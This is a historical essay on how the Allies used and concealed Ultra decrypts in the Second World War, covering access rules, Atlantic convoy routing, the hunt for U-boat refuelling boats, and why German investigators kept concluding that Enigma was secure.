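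If a commander wanted his subordinates to act on the message, he turned it into an order that left out anything only a decrypt could have revealed. Allied Force Headquarters' *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources* (1943) gives an example for lower-grade intercepts. If an intercept reveals that an enemy unit will withdraw from a hill at dusk, the commander tells his troops to stay in close contact with the enemy there and attack if he shows signs of leaving. If the enemy captures this order, he learns nothing about his own radio security. The same instructions banned the phrase "reliable source" because the enemy had worked out that it meant intercepted radio messages.

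The troops in this example do not know that the withdrawal is certain or when it will begin, so they might prepare less thoroughly for it. According to USCIB, intelligence officers in the US XXIV Corps, which fought in the Pacific, wanted to see the original decrypts instead, and the liaison officer serving with them predicted that corps headquarters would oppose any policy that made it rely on the vaguer version.

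### Which headquarters could receive Ultra

The rules for Europe took effect on 1 April 1944. The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) set out similar rules for the Pacific and Asia that July.

| Level of command | Who could see Ultra |
|---|---|
| Army group or higher | The commander, his chief of staff, and the senior intelligence, operations, planning and signals officers |
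| Army, or an air command of similar rank | The commander, his chief of staff, and the senior intelligence and operations officers |
| Corps | Normally nobody. If the corps was operating independently, a higher commander could authorise its commander, chief of staff, and senior intelligence and operations officers |
| Division | Nobody in Europe. In the Pacific and Asia, the same exception as for a corps, though USCIB found no case of its use |
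| Below division | Nobody |

The British Admiralty ran its own Ultra service for the fleet, since there was no room for an SLU on every admiral's ship.

A commander who wanted to add an officer to his list had to apply through the SLU to London or Washington and give his reasons. Every new recipient learned what the source was, read the rules and signed a statement. When he left the post he lost his access, and his superiors were supposed to avoid sending him anywhere the enemy might capture him. For the Pacific and Asia, the War Department stated that no post by itself entitled an officer to Ultra.

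Commanders made good use of the provision for extra officers, which USCIB calls a "loophole". The US Third Army added two more intelligence officers, and the Ninth Air Force added several, including the officer who chose its targets. The American Ultra officers thought these additions were often necessary because the standard list was based on job titles, and an officer's title did not always match his work. They recommended briefing only the commander and his intelligence chief at first, and choosing the others after watching who did what. They most often wanted to add the chief target officer, the officer who kept track of enemy units, and the head of signals intelligence.

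Practice also varied between headquarters. An American officer visiting Italy found that even the operations chief of the US Fifth Army was not allowed to see Ultra. The army group above it had sixteen recipients, but few apart from the intelligence officers ever looked at an original decrypt. For the others, access mainly meant being allowed to stay at the nine o'clock staff meeting when everyone else had to leave.

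### Marshall's letter and the American Ultra officers

On 15 March 1944, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, wrote to General Eisenhower, who was preparing the invasion of Normandy, to explain how American field commands would receive Ultra. The head of Bletchley Park would provide and control the SLUs. The War Department's intelligence office in London would also attach one or more American officers, known as representatives, to each of these commands. These officers would assess the decrypts, present them to the commander in a usable form, help combine them with other intelligence, and advise him on how to act without endangering the source.

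Through these officers, the army was already providing intelligence with an estimate of its significance, as the congressional committee would ask for two years later. The change had begun soon after Pearl Harbor. According to HistoryNet, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to know whether the codebreakers or their procedures had been at fault. His inquiry led to reforms directed largely by Alfred McCormack, a New York lawyer. McCormack helped build up Special Branch, the War Department office that analysed decrypts and recruited most of the representatives.

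About twenty-eight men served as representatives in Europe, and only two of them were regular soldiers. Most were lawyers in civilian life, and the rest included teachers, reporters, an engineer and a company executive. Hut 3 trained them before they joined their commands. Some thought this training was enough, but others regretted knowing so little about tactics or the German army. They worked long hours seven days a week, and most had nobody to relieve them.

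The representatives belonged to the War Department rather than to the commander's staff, so they could more easily correct officers who outranked them. They needed this independence because commanders were often tempted to act on Ultra without a cover story. They read the staff's intelligence summaries before release and removed anything that revealed the source. They could also remove reports that they knew from Ultra to be wrong, without telling the author why.

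The rest of the staff could see that each representative was a newcomer with a locked office and regular visits from the general. Cover titles such as "Russian Liaison" or "GAF Specialist" (for German Air Force) did little to stop their curiosity. At several headquarters, people who had not been told became jealous and made the representatives' work harder. According to the field review, the intelligence chief should have gathered the staff at the outset, told them that special information was arriving that did not concern them, and forbidden them to speculate. At Sixth Army Group, the American Ultra officer suspected that a French liaison officer, Major de Chiselle, had a good idea of what was going on but was too much of a gentleman to ask.

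Some representatives had to stage a "show" at the daily briefing to keep their generals interested. The representative at the US Ninth Army won his audience over at the siege of Brest in 1944 by using Ultra to show that the army's estimate of the German garrison was 50 per cent too low. A count of prisoners proved him right within a week.

On New Year's Day 1945, German fighters attacked Allied airfields in Belgium, the Netherlands and France at dawn. The commander of the American IX Tactical Air Command had wanted only to go on the offensive, but he put patrols over his own airfields at first light because of indications from Ultra. When the Germans reached two of the airfields, American patrols were already in the air and held them off until other squadrons could take off. This account comes from the Ultra representatives themselves, who had an interest in showing that Ultra mattered. At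 other Allied airfields that morning, the Germans destroyed rows of aircraft on the ground.

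## Avoiding U-boats or hunting them: naval Enigma in the Atlantic

At sea, the Allies could often use a decrypt without attacking anyone. If Bletchley Park found out where German U-boats were waiting, the Admiralty could send a convoy round them. This evasive routing revealed very little, because the U-boat crews saw empty sea, as they did on most days, and could not tell whether a convoy had avoided them or had never been coming their way.

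Convoys also changed course for many other reasons. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1952), a secret US Navy study, covered convoys between Britain and North America from December 1942 to May 1943. All but one changed route at least once. U-boats were clearly the reason for about a fifth of the changes, and perhaps for as many as half. Other changes were made because of weather or ice, or as a routine measure to confuse the Germans. A U-boat captain who noticed a detour could therefore explain it without suspecting his cipher.

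A sinking at a remote meeting place was much harder to explain. From 1942, large U-boats carried fuel to smaller ones in the mid-Atlantic. According to *Growth, Significance and Decline of the U-boat Refueling Fleet*, a chapter of a US Navy history, the Germans chose meeting places far from known convoy routes and beyond the range of land-based aircraft. They enciphered the positions a second time and told approaching boats to keep radio silence. If an American aircraft carrier arrived at one of these places on the right day, U-boat headquarters had good reason to ask how the Americans had known where to send it.

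### The German supply ships in June 1941

In May 1941, the British captured a German weather trawler and the submarine U-110, along with papers that gave them the naval Enigma settings for about two months. At the time, the German navy had tankers and supply ships waiting in remote parts of the Atlantic to serve the battleship *Bismarck*, other surface raiders and U-boats. The British sank the *Bismarck* on 27 May. In June, guided largely by decrypts, they sank or captured at least six of the supply ships or forced their crews to scuttle them.

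Historians of naval Enigma report that the Admiralty meant to spare two of these ships, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, because losing all the ships at once might make the Germans suspicious. But on 4 June, British crews who did not know of this plan found both by chance. They captured the *Gedania*, and the *Gonzenheim*'s crew scuttled her.

To protect the two ships, the Admiralty would have had to order its captains to ignore enemy tankers, and the captains would have wondered why. The secrecy around Ultra therefore made it harder to limit its use. The German navy investigated the losses but kept using Enigma.

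### Evasive routing in late 1941

The British then used naval decrypts mainly to steer convoys away from U-boats. According to Hinsley, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month from July to December. He cites a calculation that the diversions saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea.

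The fall in sinkings accounts for about two-thirds of this saving:

(282,000 − 120,000) × 6 = 972,000 tons

The other half a million tons or so is shipping that the extra U-boats would supposedly have sunk. For the total to be right, losses without Ultra would have had to average about 370,000 tons a month, almost a third more than in the spring. The estimate therefore assumes that, without Ultra, each U-boat would have kept sinking ships at about its old rate.

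Ultra alone does not explain the fall in shipping losses, though HistoryNet argues that it does, on the grounds that the British had no new technology, extra escorts or wider air cover. In the middle of 1941, British and Canadian warships began to escort convoys all the way across the Atlantic, and the Americans joined them in September. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hinsley counts this move as an indirect success for Ultra, because decrypts had helped the British sink so many Axis supply ships there, but it was not a result of rerouting convoys. Rerouting probably saved a great many ships, though 350 may be too high a figure for rerouting alone.

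### Losing the U-boat messages and recovering them

In February 1942, the Atlantic U-boats adopted the fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. Allied losses that year were terrible, but they are a poor measure of Ultra's value. For the first half of the year, many U-boats were off the American coast, where merchant ships sailed alone with hardly any protection, so there were no convoys that decrypts could have helped reroute.

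The U-boats returned to the main convoy routes in the autumn, and losses there rose sharply. By then the Germans were also reading part of the Allied convoy code. The Operations Evaluation Group estimated that U-boats were about two and a half times as effective at finding convoys that their headquarters had identified from decrypts as at finding convoys on which it had no such intelligence. It thought that about 100 fewer ships might have been lost between July 1942 and March 1944 if the Germans had not had this source. Both German codebreaking and the gap in Ultra therefore contributed to the losses of late 1942.

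After Bletchley got back into the U-boat cipher, the decrypts allowed the Allies to move some convoys off their usual routes. In the first two weeks of January 1943, the U-boats found only one convoy. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, wrote in his war diary on 15 January that the enemy must have begun scattering its convoys again, and that he could not understand why the English had kept to almost the same routes for six months. He could therefore explain the change without supposing that his cipher had been broken.

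Evasive routing became less effective as the number of U-boats grew, because a convoy that avoided one group could easily run into another. In December 1942 the Germans had an average of 35 boats in the area the convoys crossed, and by March 1943 they had 70. The Operations Evaluation Group studied the U-boat patrol groups in the North Atlantic from March 1943 to March 1944. In 20 cases the Allies had decrypts in time, and the U-boats still found a convoy in 16 of them. In 17 cases the decrypts came too late or not at all, and the U-boats found a convoy in 15 of them.

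The decrypts still helped some convoys, even though these results look almost the same. Some detours delayed the U-boats so much that they had to give up the chase soon after finding the convoy. Others kept a pack searching empty sea while different convoys passed safely elsewhere.

By May 1943, the Allies were winning the convoy battles by sinking U-boats that came close to the convoys. From February to May, the Germans lost 60 U-boats in the North Atlantic convoy war, 30 to land-based aircraft, 27 to surface ships and only 3 to carrier aircraft. The U-boats sank eight merchant ships for every boat they lost in March, but in May they sank 19 ships and lost 34 boats. On 24 May, Dönitz ordered nearly all the U-boats to leave the North Atlantic.

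### The dispute between the Admiralty and the US Navy

The US Navy wanted to use decrypts to attack the refuelling U-boats, nicknamed "milk cows". An unsigned report to its commander, Admiral Ernest King, argued that losing several would weaken the U-boat fleet "out of all proportion" to their number. The Germans had to arrange refuelling well ahead, so the Americans could often learn where it would take place a week or ten days in advance.

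Admiral Dudley Pound, the professional head of the Royal Navy, objected. In April 1943 cables quoted by HistoryNet, Pound wrote, "We should not risk what is so valuable to us," and King replied, "We are not deriving fullest value from it." Pound also warned that losing the source then would raise Allied shipping losses by 50 to 100 per cent, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

Pound's warning gives a rough value for V in the rule G > Δp × V. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack raises the chance of losing the source by 5 percentage points and that the codebreakers would need six months to recover it. U-boats sank 48 ships in North Atlantic convoys in March 1943. If that figure doubled for six months, the Allies would lose another 288 ships, so the attack carries an expected loss of about 14 ships. At May's rate of 19 ships a month, the expected loss is under 6.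 It fell further once most of the U-boats had left the area.

Both admirals' positions were therefore reasonable, but Pound's was stronger in April than in June. He also had reason to consider the effects outside the Atlantic, because a German navy that stopped trusting Enigma could have warned the army and air force.

King could not have done much in April anyway. In the winter and spring, the Allies knew the time and place of many refuelling meetings but attacked none of them, as far as is known. *Growth, Significance and Decline of the U-boat Refueling Fleet* attributes this mainly to a shortage of ships and secondarily to fear of revealing the secret. That spring, the Allies had only one large carrier and one escort carrier (a small carrier, often converted from a merchant ship) assigned to hunting submarines in the Atlantic. By summer they had five escort carriers.

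The dispute resumed in March 1944, after aircraft from the escort carrier *Block Island* sank two U-boats that were believed to be heading for a refuelling meeting. Pound's successor, Admiral Andrew Cunningham, urged King to stop attacking refuelling operations in case the Germans made major changes to Enigma. King refused, arguing that restraining the carriers would only make the Germans more suspicious. This was a weak argument, because the Germans could easily have credited their own precautions if the attacks had stopped.

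### The attacks on refuelling U-boats

The campaign began with Dönitz's withdrawal. On 24 May he ordered sixteen U-boats to a position disguised by a code for map squares. Rodger Winn, who ran the Admiralty's Submarine Tracking Room, thought they were going to an area about 200 miles east of Nova Scotia. Kenneth Knowles, his American counterpart, correctly placed their destination about 600 miles southwest of the Azores.

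The Americans used this intelligence both to avoid the waiting U-boats and to hunt them. They first sent a convoy well to the south of the U-boats, then sent the escort carrier *Bogue* to attack them. In early June its aircraft sank one U-boat and damaged others.

On 8 June, aircraft from *Bogue* damaged U-758. U-boat headquarters sent two refuelling boats, U-118 and U-460, to help. The Allies decrypted the order in time, and on 12 June *Bogue*'s aircraft sank U-118. *US Anti-Submarine CVE Task Groups and The Critical Refueling Rendezvous*, another chapter of the US Navy history, stresses that a single attack could upset the whole refuelling network, because each boat's plans depended on fuel from another.

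At the end of May, the Germans had nine refuelling U-boats in service. By the end of the year they had added three and lost ten, which left two. They lost three more between April and July 1944.

Most German U-boats were too small to operate for long in distant waters without refuelling. The common 500-ton type could spend only 16 to 20 days on patrol in the most promising areas, but 32 to 36 if it refuelled there. Even in January and February 1943, with seven or eight refuelling boats in service, the Germans had sometimes disbanded U-boat groups early because they could not deliver enough fuel. Without the refuelling boats, most of the fleet could no longer make long patrols or keep up extended attacks on convoys far from base.

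### How much did Ultra contribute?

The historian Clay Blair, quoted by the blog *WWII Myths* (2012), counts nine German refuelling boats lost in the summer of 1943 and says that Enigma decrypts helped the Allies sink only two of them. He rejects as a myth the popular claim that decrypts allowed the Allies to wipe out the refuelling fleet that summer. His source is the Operations Evaluation Group, which reviewed all sixteen refuelling boats that the Germans lost during the war.

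| Refuelling boats lost | Number | Contribution of decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| In 1942 | 2 | None, because the Allies could not read the U-boat cipher |
| On the way to or from their stations | 6 | None, because headquarters did not mention the boats by radio until they arrived |
| On station, without a timely decrypt | 3 | No evidence of direct help |
| On station, soon after a timely decrypt | 5 | Precise enough to lead attackers to the boat |

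Blair's two cases are U-118 and U-117. Aircraft from the escort carrier *Card* sank U-117 on 7 August while it was trying to refuel another boat. The other three cases with timely decrypts came later, in October 1943 and in April and June 1944.

But Blair's count leaves out the indirect help from decrypts. In July 1943, the Allies often read messages two weeks or more late, but the carriers still found their targets. Earlier decrypts had taught Allied analysts how the Germans organised refuelling and which boats carried the fuel. Allied radio operators could recognise some boats by their transmitters' characteristics or by the way the German operators tapped out Morse code. If direction finding (taking bearings on a radio signal from several places) showed a burst of messages from one small area, the analysts could guess that a refuelling meeting was under way.

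The group also tried to measure the direct effect by studying a large area of the mid-Atlantic from June to mid-September 1943. It treated a U-boat as "in peril" for five days after the date of a position or meeting given in a decrypt, if the Allies had read the message in time.

| | U-boat days | Attacks | Sinkings | Chance of being sunk per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In peril from a decrypt | 246 | 9 | 5 | 2.0% |
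| Not in peril | 1,673 | 35 | 10 | 0.6% |

A boat whose position the Allies had decrypted was therefore about three times as likely to be sunk on a given day. But the comparison rests on only fifteen sinkings, and some of the difference may be because U-boats were easier to attack while refuelling. Two-thirds of the boats sunk were not in peril by this definition.

Aircraft, escorts and new equipment were at least as important. Carriers brought aircraft to areas that land-based aircraft could not reach, and better radar helped the crews find U-boats on the surface. *Card*'s aircraft sank U-117 with a new torpedo that homed on the sound of its propellers. Dönitz also helped the Allies by ordering his boats to stay on the surface and fight back when aircraft found them.

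In the convoy war as a whole, the average U-boat found convoys about two-thirds as often between September 1943 and March 1944 as in late 1942, but sank ships at about a sixth of the earlier rate. These figures suggest that a U-boat that found a convoy sank about a quarter as many ships as before. Stronger escorts and aircraft probably explain much of this drop. Ultra had more influence on whether U-boats found convoys, though the Germans had also lost most of their access to Allied convoy messages in June 1943. The Operations Evaluation Group thought it impossible to determine how much each cause contributed.

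### Direction finding as a cover story

The US Navy sent commanders at sea in the Atlantic estimates of U-boat positions instead of decrypts, and attributed the estimates to direction finding, as USCIB describes. Knowles met the carrier commanders before they sailed, and they learned to trust him, though most had no access to Ultra. One called him a "soothsayer" and said his group had based its operations entirely on these estimates.

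Direction finding was a good cover because it was a real and important source. Dönitz controlled his boats closely by radio, and they replied often. The Germans knew that the Allies could take bearings on these signals. They also read some Allied reports on U-boat positions, which named direction finding as the source, and their investigators accepted this explanation.

The cover was weakest at the refuelling meetings, because no one can take a bearing on a boat that keeps radio silence. A boat in trouble might still break silence, but repeated successful attacks on silent boats in remote waters were harder to explain. After one such sinking, Winn told Knowles that his estimate had been "too true to be good". Knowles later admitted that the Americans had "skated on some pretty thin ice".

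The disguise also misled the US Navy's own operations analysts, who calculated during the war how many aircraft it would take to hunt submarines in a given area. For security reasons, nobody told them which searches had relied on decrypts, so they could not distinguish crews who had searched a large area from crews who had flown to a position that the Germans had sent by radio. The 1952 study was partly meant to find out whether this had distorted figures that the navy still used for planning. Its director recommended reconsidering earlier conclusions reached without taking decrypts into account.

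In January 1943 a convoy of tankers was carrying aviation fuel from Trinidad to the Mediterranean. Decrypts revealed a large group of U-boats north of the Azores, so the Allies ordered the convoy to pass to the south. Its commander went north anyway because his escorts needed to refuel and the weather was better there. The U-boats found the convoy, and only two tankers reached port.

The commander had just served in the Admiralty's convoy routing section and, according to HistoryNet, must have had some idea why convoys changed course. But the Admiralty did not normally tell escort commanders that a warning came from the U-boats' own messages, so he could more easily treat the new route as ordinary advice, to be weighed against his fuel and the weather. He might have disobeyed anyway, but knowing the source would have given him a much better idea of the danger.

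## Why German investigators cleared Enigma

The German navy asked its experts several times whether the enemy could be reading Enigma, and each time they concluded that the enemy could not be reading it regularly. The army's analysts were less sure. By 1944 they had worked out in theory how an enemy might read it, but the German forces were still using Enigma when the war ended.

### Polish decrypts, 1939

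After the conquest of Poland, the German army found decrypts of its own messages among captured Polish papers. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, which the NSA kept secret until 2007, describes how alarmed army analysts then tried to find out how the Poles had read them. (Wicher was the Polish name for the project.) Another document showed that the Polish cipher bureau had paid two mathematics students unusually high salaries. But the Poles had told very few people how they broke Enigma, and the Germans never identified or questioned anyone who could explain it.

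The analysts correctly saw that enciphering each message's rotor position twice could give away the settings, but they thought an enemy would need a special machine or a very long run on punched-card equipment. They doubted that the Poles had gone to such trouble, but the Poles had built such a machine, the bomba. The army dropped the double encipherment in 1940 and, according to Meyer, raised the number of letter pairs swapped on the plugboard from six to ten. It did not pursue the matter further.

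### The naval inquiry of October 1941

In September 1941, Dönitz noticed that convoys were slipping past his patrol lines and asked whether the British had broken his cipher. According to the Naval Submarine League's digest of a 1985 article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, the Naval War Staff told him on 19 September that this was out of the question, but still ordered an investigation. Nine days later, he learned that a British submarine had surprised two U-boats at a refuelling meeting in the Cape Verde Islands, and he told the staff that "either our ciphers have been compromised or treason is involved".

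The naval communications service had a small group responsible for protecting German ciphers. The investigators picked out four suspicious cases and looked for the most likely explanation of each. Dönitz received their report on 24 October.

| Suspicious case | The investigators' explanation |
|---|---|
| A British message of 6 September placed U-boats in the South Atlantic while they were still on their way there, supposedly in radio silence | The boats had radioed their positions west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker |
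| A British submarine appeared at the Cape Verde meeting | The British would have sent more than one submarine to trap three U-boats, so it was probably checking likely supply points |
| The British captured the supply ship *Gedania* and the submarine U-570 | Both crews had time to destroy the most important code books |
| A British order of 17 September routed ships as if the British knew where U-boats were patrolling | The British had sightings, air reconnaissance, direction finding and good staff officers |

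The investigators noticed that U-111 had sent an enciphered message naming the bay where the Cape Verde meeting would take place. If the enemy had read that message, that would have explained the submarine's arrival better than chance, but the investigators complained only that too many naval offices had access to U-boat messages.

The investigators' evidence about U-570 came partly from British press reports. In December, Dönitz passed on information from a "special source" that the crew had destroyed the cipher papers. The information may have come from prisoners writing home in a prearranged code, or British intelligence may have planted it.

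The investigators accepted that the British might have an Enigma machine, but thought it would be of little use without the current settings, because trial and error was so unlikely to find them. In October, the month of their report, Bletchley was reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after the Germans sent them, and all fifteen Allied convoys avoided the patrol lines.

The investigators also explained the cases one at a time, which made the evidence against Enigma look weaker than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer begins with a 5 per cent suspicion that the enemy is reading his cipher, and that each of four incidents is twice as likely if he is right. One incident raises his suspicion to just under 10 per cent, which he might reasonably dismiss. If the incidents are independent, all four together raise it to 46 per cent.

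Although the report cleared Enigma and the navy never concluded that Ultra existed, the navy went ahead with a separate cipher, Triton, for the Atlantic U-boats and limited it to eight commands and six flotillas. It had already planned the change, and the capture of U-570 made it more urgent. In February 1942 the navy added the fourth rotor to Triton, and Bletchley could not read the cipher for ten months.

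### Renewed doubts in early 1943

Dönitz again suspected that the U-boat cipher was compromised in early February 1943, soon after Bletchley had started reading it again. The Naval War Staff once more concluded that the cipher was secure and concentrated on countering Allied radar. The U-boats' successes against convoys in March seemed to prove the staff right.

In late April, the navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, read an Allied report that placed five U-boats around a point in the mid-Atlantic. According to Weapons and Warfare, Dönitz noted that boats had been refuelling there and that none had used its radio for several days. He called this "disquieting" because direction finding could not easily explain how the Allies had located them. A few days later, partly because he was worried about ciphers, he dismissed Admiral Maertens, the head of naval communications. Maertens's successor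 was his own chief of staff, Ludwig Stummel, who maintained that repeated investigations had shown Enigma to be unbreakable.

After the heavy U-boat losses in May, the staff again blamed radar. It dismissed rumours that the Allies were reading U-boat messages as propaganda meant to damage the crews' morale.

Radar could reasonably explain many of the losses, but it helps an aircraft find a U-boat only at fairly close range. It does not explain why Allied forces kept searching the right part of the ocean.

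### The report from Washington, August 1943

On 10 August 1943, the German navy received a message from the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, whose office in Switzerland had heard that the Allies had been decrypting orders to U-boats for several months. The message, quoted in *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014), attributes the information to a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. It is unclear whether this person was a German agent or had talked to Swiss officials who passed the information on. Meyer writes that the Abwehr considered the source its best in Washington.

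By then, the navy's own study of its meetings at sea had found that Allied forces turned up at every one during a period in early August. The staff considered whether the Allies had broken Enigma, but treated this as only a tentative possibility and preferred to blame radar and treason.

In reply to the Abwehr's warning, the naval security staff said that continuous reading of Enigma messages was out of the question. It conceded that the Allies might have captured some current settings from a sinking U-boat, and ordered a change of settings based on the keyword Andromeda. Under this procedure, operators opened a sealed envelope and used the letters of a secret word to shift the settings on their printed lists. If the word began with D, the fourth letter of the alphabet, they added four to each rotor number.

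The change gave some protection against an enemy who had captured the list but not the word. According to an Allied study, he would have to try 208 combinations: 8 rotor orders, each with 26 versions of the plugboard. It gave no protection against an enemy who worked out each day's settings from the messages themselves, because he could find the shifted settings the same way.

The navy later admitted that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but insisted that they could have done so only by obtaining all the cipher documents and the keyword, through capture or betrayal.

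In March 1944, the Allies sank the submarine UIT-22 and the tanker *Brake* at an Indian Ocean meeting place without first arranging a cover story. This set off another crisis, and the staff again wrongly reassured Dönitz that direction finding was responsible. But the navy also began to give individual U-boats their own Enigma settings, and by late 1944 this had made it much harder for the Allies to read their messages.

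### Why counting the settings misled them

Enigma had so many possible settings that trying them all seemed hopeless. An army operator chose three rotors from a set of five and put them in order, which he could do in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways. Each rotor had 26 starting positions, or 26³ = 17,576 for all three. He then joined ten pairs of letters on the plugboard, and the number of ways to do that is

26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) ≈ 150.7 million million

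Multiplying the three numbers gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, even without counting those of the outer rings. This is close to the 150 million million million that National History Day quotes from Hinsley. Trying them all at a million a second would take about five million years.

Bletchley did not need to try every Enigma setting. Nearly all of the huge number of possible settings came from the plugboard, and the bombe avoided searching those one by one. At each rotor position, it assumed that one letter was plugged to another and followed the consequences through the crib. If the consequences contradicted each other, it could reject every plugboard arrangement that included that pair at that position.

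| Part of the setting | Possibilities | Did the bombe try each one? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the rotors | 60 | Yes |
| Starting positions | 17,576 | Yes |
| Plugboard | About 150.7 million million | No, a contradiction ruled out vast numbers at once |

This left 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 rotor settings to test. At an illustrative speed of twenty a second, one machine would need about fifteen hours and ten machines about an hour and a half. Bletchley still had to guess a crib correctly and check the results, but the job could now be done in hours.

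Raising the number of plugged pairs from six to ten multiplied the total number of settings by about 1,500 but added no rotor positions for the bombe to test. The navy's fourth rotor multiplied the starting positions by 26, which is why it caused Bletchley much more trouble. *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (Ratcliff, 2003) attributes the Germans' misplaced trust to neglect of the practical mathematics of cipher machines.

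Thimbleby (2016), in *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses*, identifies two flaws that German reviewers repeatedly missed. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, and if it turned A into B, it also turned B into A at the same setting. The first flaw let codebreakers rule out many positions for a crib at a glance, and the second made Welchman's improvement to the bombe possible. Thimbleby argues that German engineers could have removed both with simple technology of the time. Instead they added rotors and other complications, and the more effort they put into these, the harder it became to admit that the basic design was flawed.

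*Information on the Enigma cipher machine found in the War Diary* (2017) translates entries showing that the army's cipher section not only counted settings but also tried to break the German machines' ciphers. By July 1943 its analysts could read almost all Croatian messages sent on a commercial Enigma that had no plugboard, so they knew how much the security of the German machines depended on the plugboard.

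In May 1943 German investigators studied an attack that lined up many messages enciphered with overlapping rotor positions. They put its chance of success at under 1 per cent unless operators sent more than 100,000 letters on the same settings. They thought the work would be too much for any machine they had or were developing, but planned to examine whether far better enemy machines could do it.

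A year later, in May 1944, the German investigators reached the more worrying conclusion that an enemy with a large set of machines could recover the army's daily settings from four overlapping messages of about 250 letters each. They also found a general method, using one large machine, for cases where the enemy knew some of the original text. The entry is too brief to show how the method worked, but Bletchley's bombe also relied on known or guessed text.

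That August, the high command's cipher bureau reported that an enemy could break the army's Enigma with a great deal of machinery, but that breaking the navy's would take too much equipment and time. Before the end of the year, a young naval officer, Hans-Joachim Frowein, showed that an enemy could solve even the four-rotor machine with a crib of 25 letters, or 50 in Meyer's account. The navy decorated him and ordered changes to the rotors, but they came too late to matter.

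The Germans had underestimated what the Allies would spend. An Allied prisoner in North Africa told them that the British and Americans were working together, using a very large "park" of punched-card machines, but according to Meyer, nobody followed this up.

### What the Germans saw in Allied messages

The B-Dienst might have discovered Ultra by reading Allied messages. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, it broke back into an important Royal Navy cipher in September 1941 and read many convoy messages until the Allies changed their cipher in June 1943. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* quotes the B-Dienst's former chief, Heinz Bonatz, who still denied in 1970 that the Allies had regularly read Enigma, partly because he believed his service would have seen signs of it in the Allied signals it was reading.

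Bonatz was right that Allied signals were a good place to look. But the Allies sent decrypts in separate ciphers that the B-Dienst could not read, so it saw the U-boat positions in Allied reports but not how the Allies had found them. The reports often gave direction finding as the source, but the positions themselves should have caused concern, especially those in the April 1943 report about boats that had kept radio silence.

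The German navy knew how an enemy could disguise information from decrypts, because it had similar rules for its own. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a study by the US Navy's codebreaking section, OP-20-G, describes the introduction to a German intelligence bulletin captured in 1944. According to the introduction, the enemy would change his ciphers if he found out that the Germans were reading them, which could destroy years of work. Officers could therefore radio urgent information from decrypts only in exceptional cases, reworded and with no mention of the source.

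German officers did not follow these rules carefully enough. They sent U-boats information that could have come only from convoy messages, and the Americans read it in Enigma decrypts. OP-20-G thought it might never have proved the leak if the Germans had obeyed their own instructions.

The Allies were not always better at protecting their ciphers. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Dermot Turing's *The Enigma Traitors* (2024) asks why both sides put far more effort into reading enemy messages than into securing their own. The Allies also had an advantage in their investigations, because they could check their suspicions against the enemy's most secret traffic.

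### Divided services and interested judges

Germany had six major codebreaking organisations when the war began, and *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) describes little cooperation among them. Weierud and Zabell do not think a shortage of talent explains the failure, since some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers, though few did so for the navy.

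The handling of the Polish evidence shows how badly the services shared information. A Captain Kempe at army headquarters held the captured papers. He was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, the chief codebreaker at the armed forces high command, and would tell him only that the papers proved the Poles had broken Enigma. Fenner never saw the papers and still doubted the claim after the war.

Meyer thinks that the navy did not know about the Polish decrypts and that the high command did not know about the warning from Washington. He blames a 1940 order from Hitler that restricted secrets to those who needed them. But he also mentions that naval representatives attended some interrogations of Polish codebreakers in 1943, so the navy probably knew something. Nobody seems to have examined the Polish decrypts, the warning from Washington and the incidents at sea in a single inquiry. According to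 the CIA's *Reviewed Action This Day*, an essay by the historian Ralph Erskine on what the Germans knew is a powerful argument for agencies to share intelligence and test alternative explanations.

The naval investigators also belonged to the organisation whose work they were judging. Stummel's division issued the navy's ciphers, oversaw their security and ran the B-Dienst. If he had declared Enigma broken, he would have had to admit that his earlier assurances were wrong and replace thousands of machines during a war.

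The German armed forces did not let their codebreakers study real German radio traffic, so the codebreakers judged Enigma as the manuals said operators should use it. They did not see the careless settings and repeated phrases that helped Bletchley. The Allies, by contrast, set up teams to attack their own ciphers and monitor their own signals for mistakes, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*.

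### Did the Germans stay confident?

Ratcliff argues that German intelligence officers stubbornly trusted Enigma during the war and for decades afterwards. When a Polish book claimed in 1967 that Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma, former German officers called this wishful thinking. They changed their minds only in 1974, after Winterbotham's book appeared. According to Ratcliff's *Search for Security*, the surviving naval inquiries show that investigators used flawed methods and refused to take fairly obvious signs of a compromise seriously.

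Although German investigators cleared Enigma, Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans "acted and spoke" as if they knew the Allies were reading it. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer had called the machine only 50 per cent secure and banned sending operational orders by radio. German forces used landlines where they could, split their traffic among more and more keys, and sent the orders for the Ardennes offensive by courier. Meyer also finds that wartime records and junior analysts show less confidence in Enigma than senior officers claimed after the war.

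These precautions show that the Germans were worried, but much of the worry was about traitors and captured documents. In February 1943 they had a better rotor ready for production, with notches that operators could rearrange to make the rotors turn less predictably. They delayed it because they still considered Enigma secure, and a factory was finishing 12,000 of the new rotors when the war ended. Meyer himself concludes that the Germans apparently never discovered that the Allies were reading Enigma, since they did not make simple changes that would have stopped it.

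Most German officials continued to deny that the enemy could regularly solve Enigma, which fits Ratcliff's account. But some no longer trusted it with their most important messages, and the army analysts of 1944 had doubts about the machine itself, which fits Meyer's.

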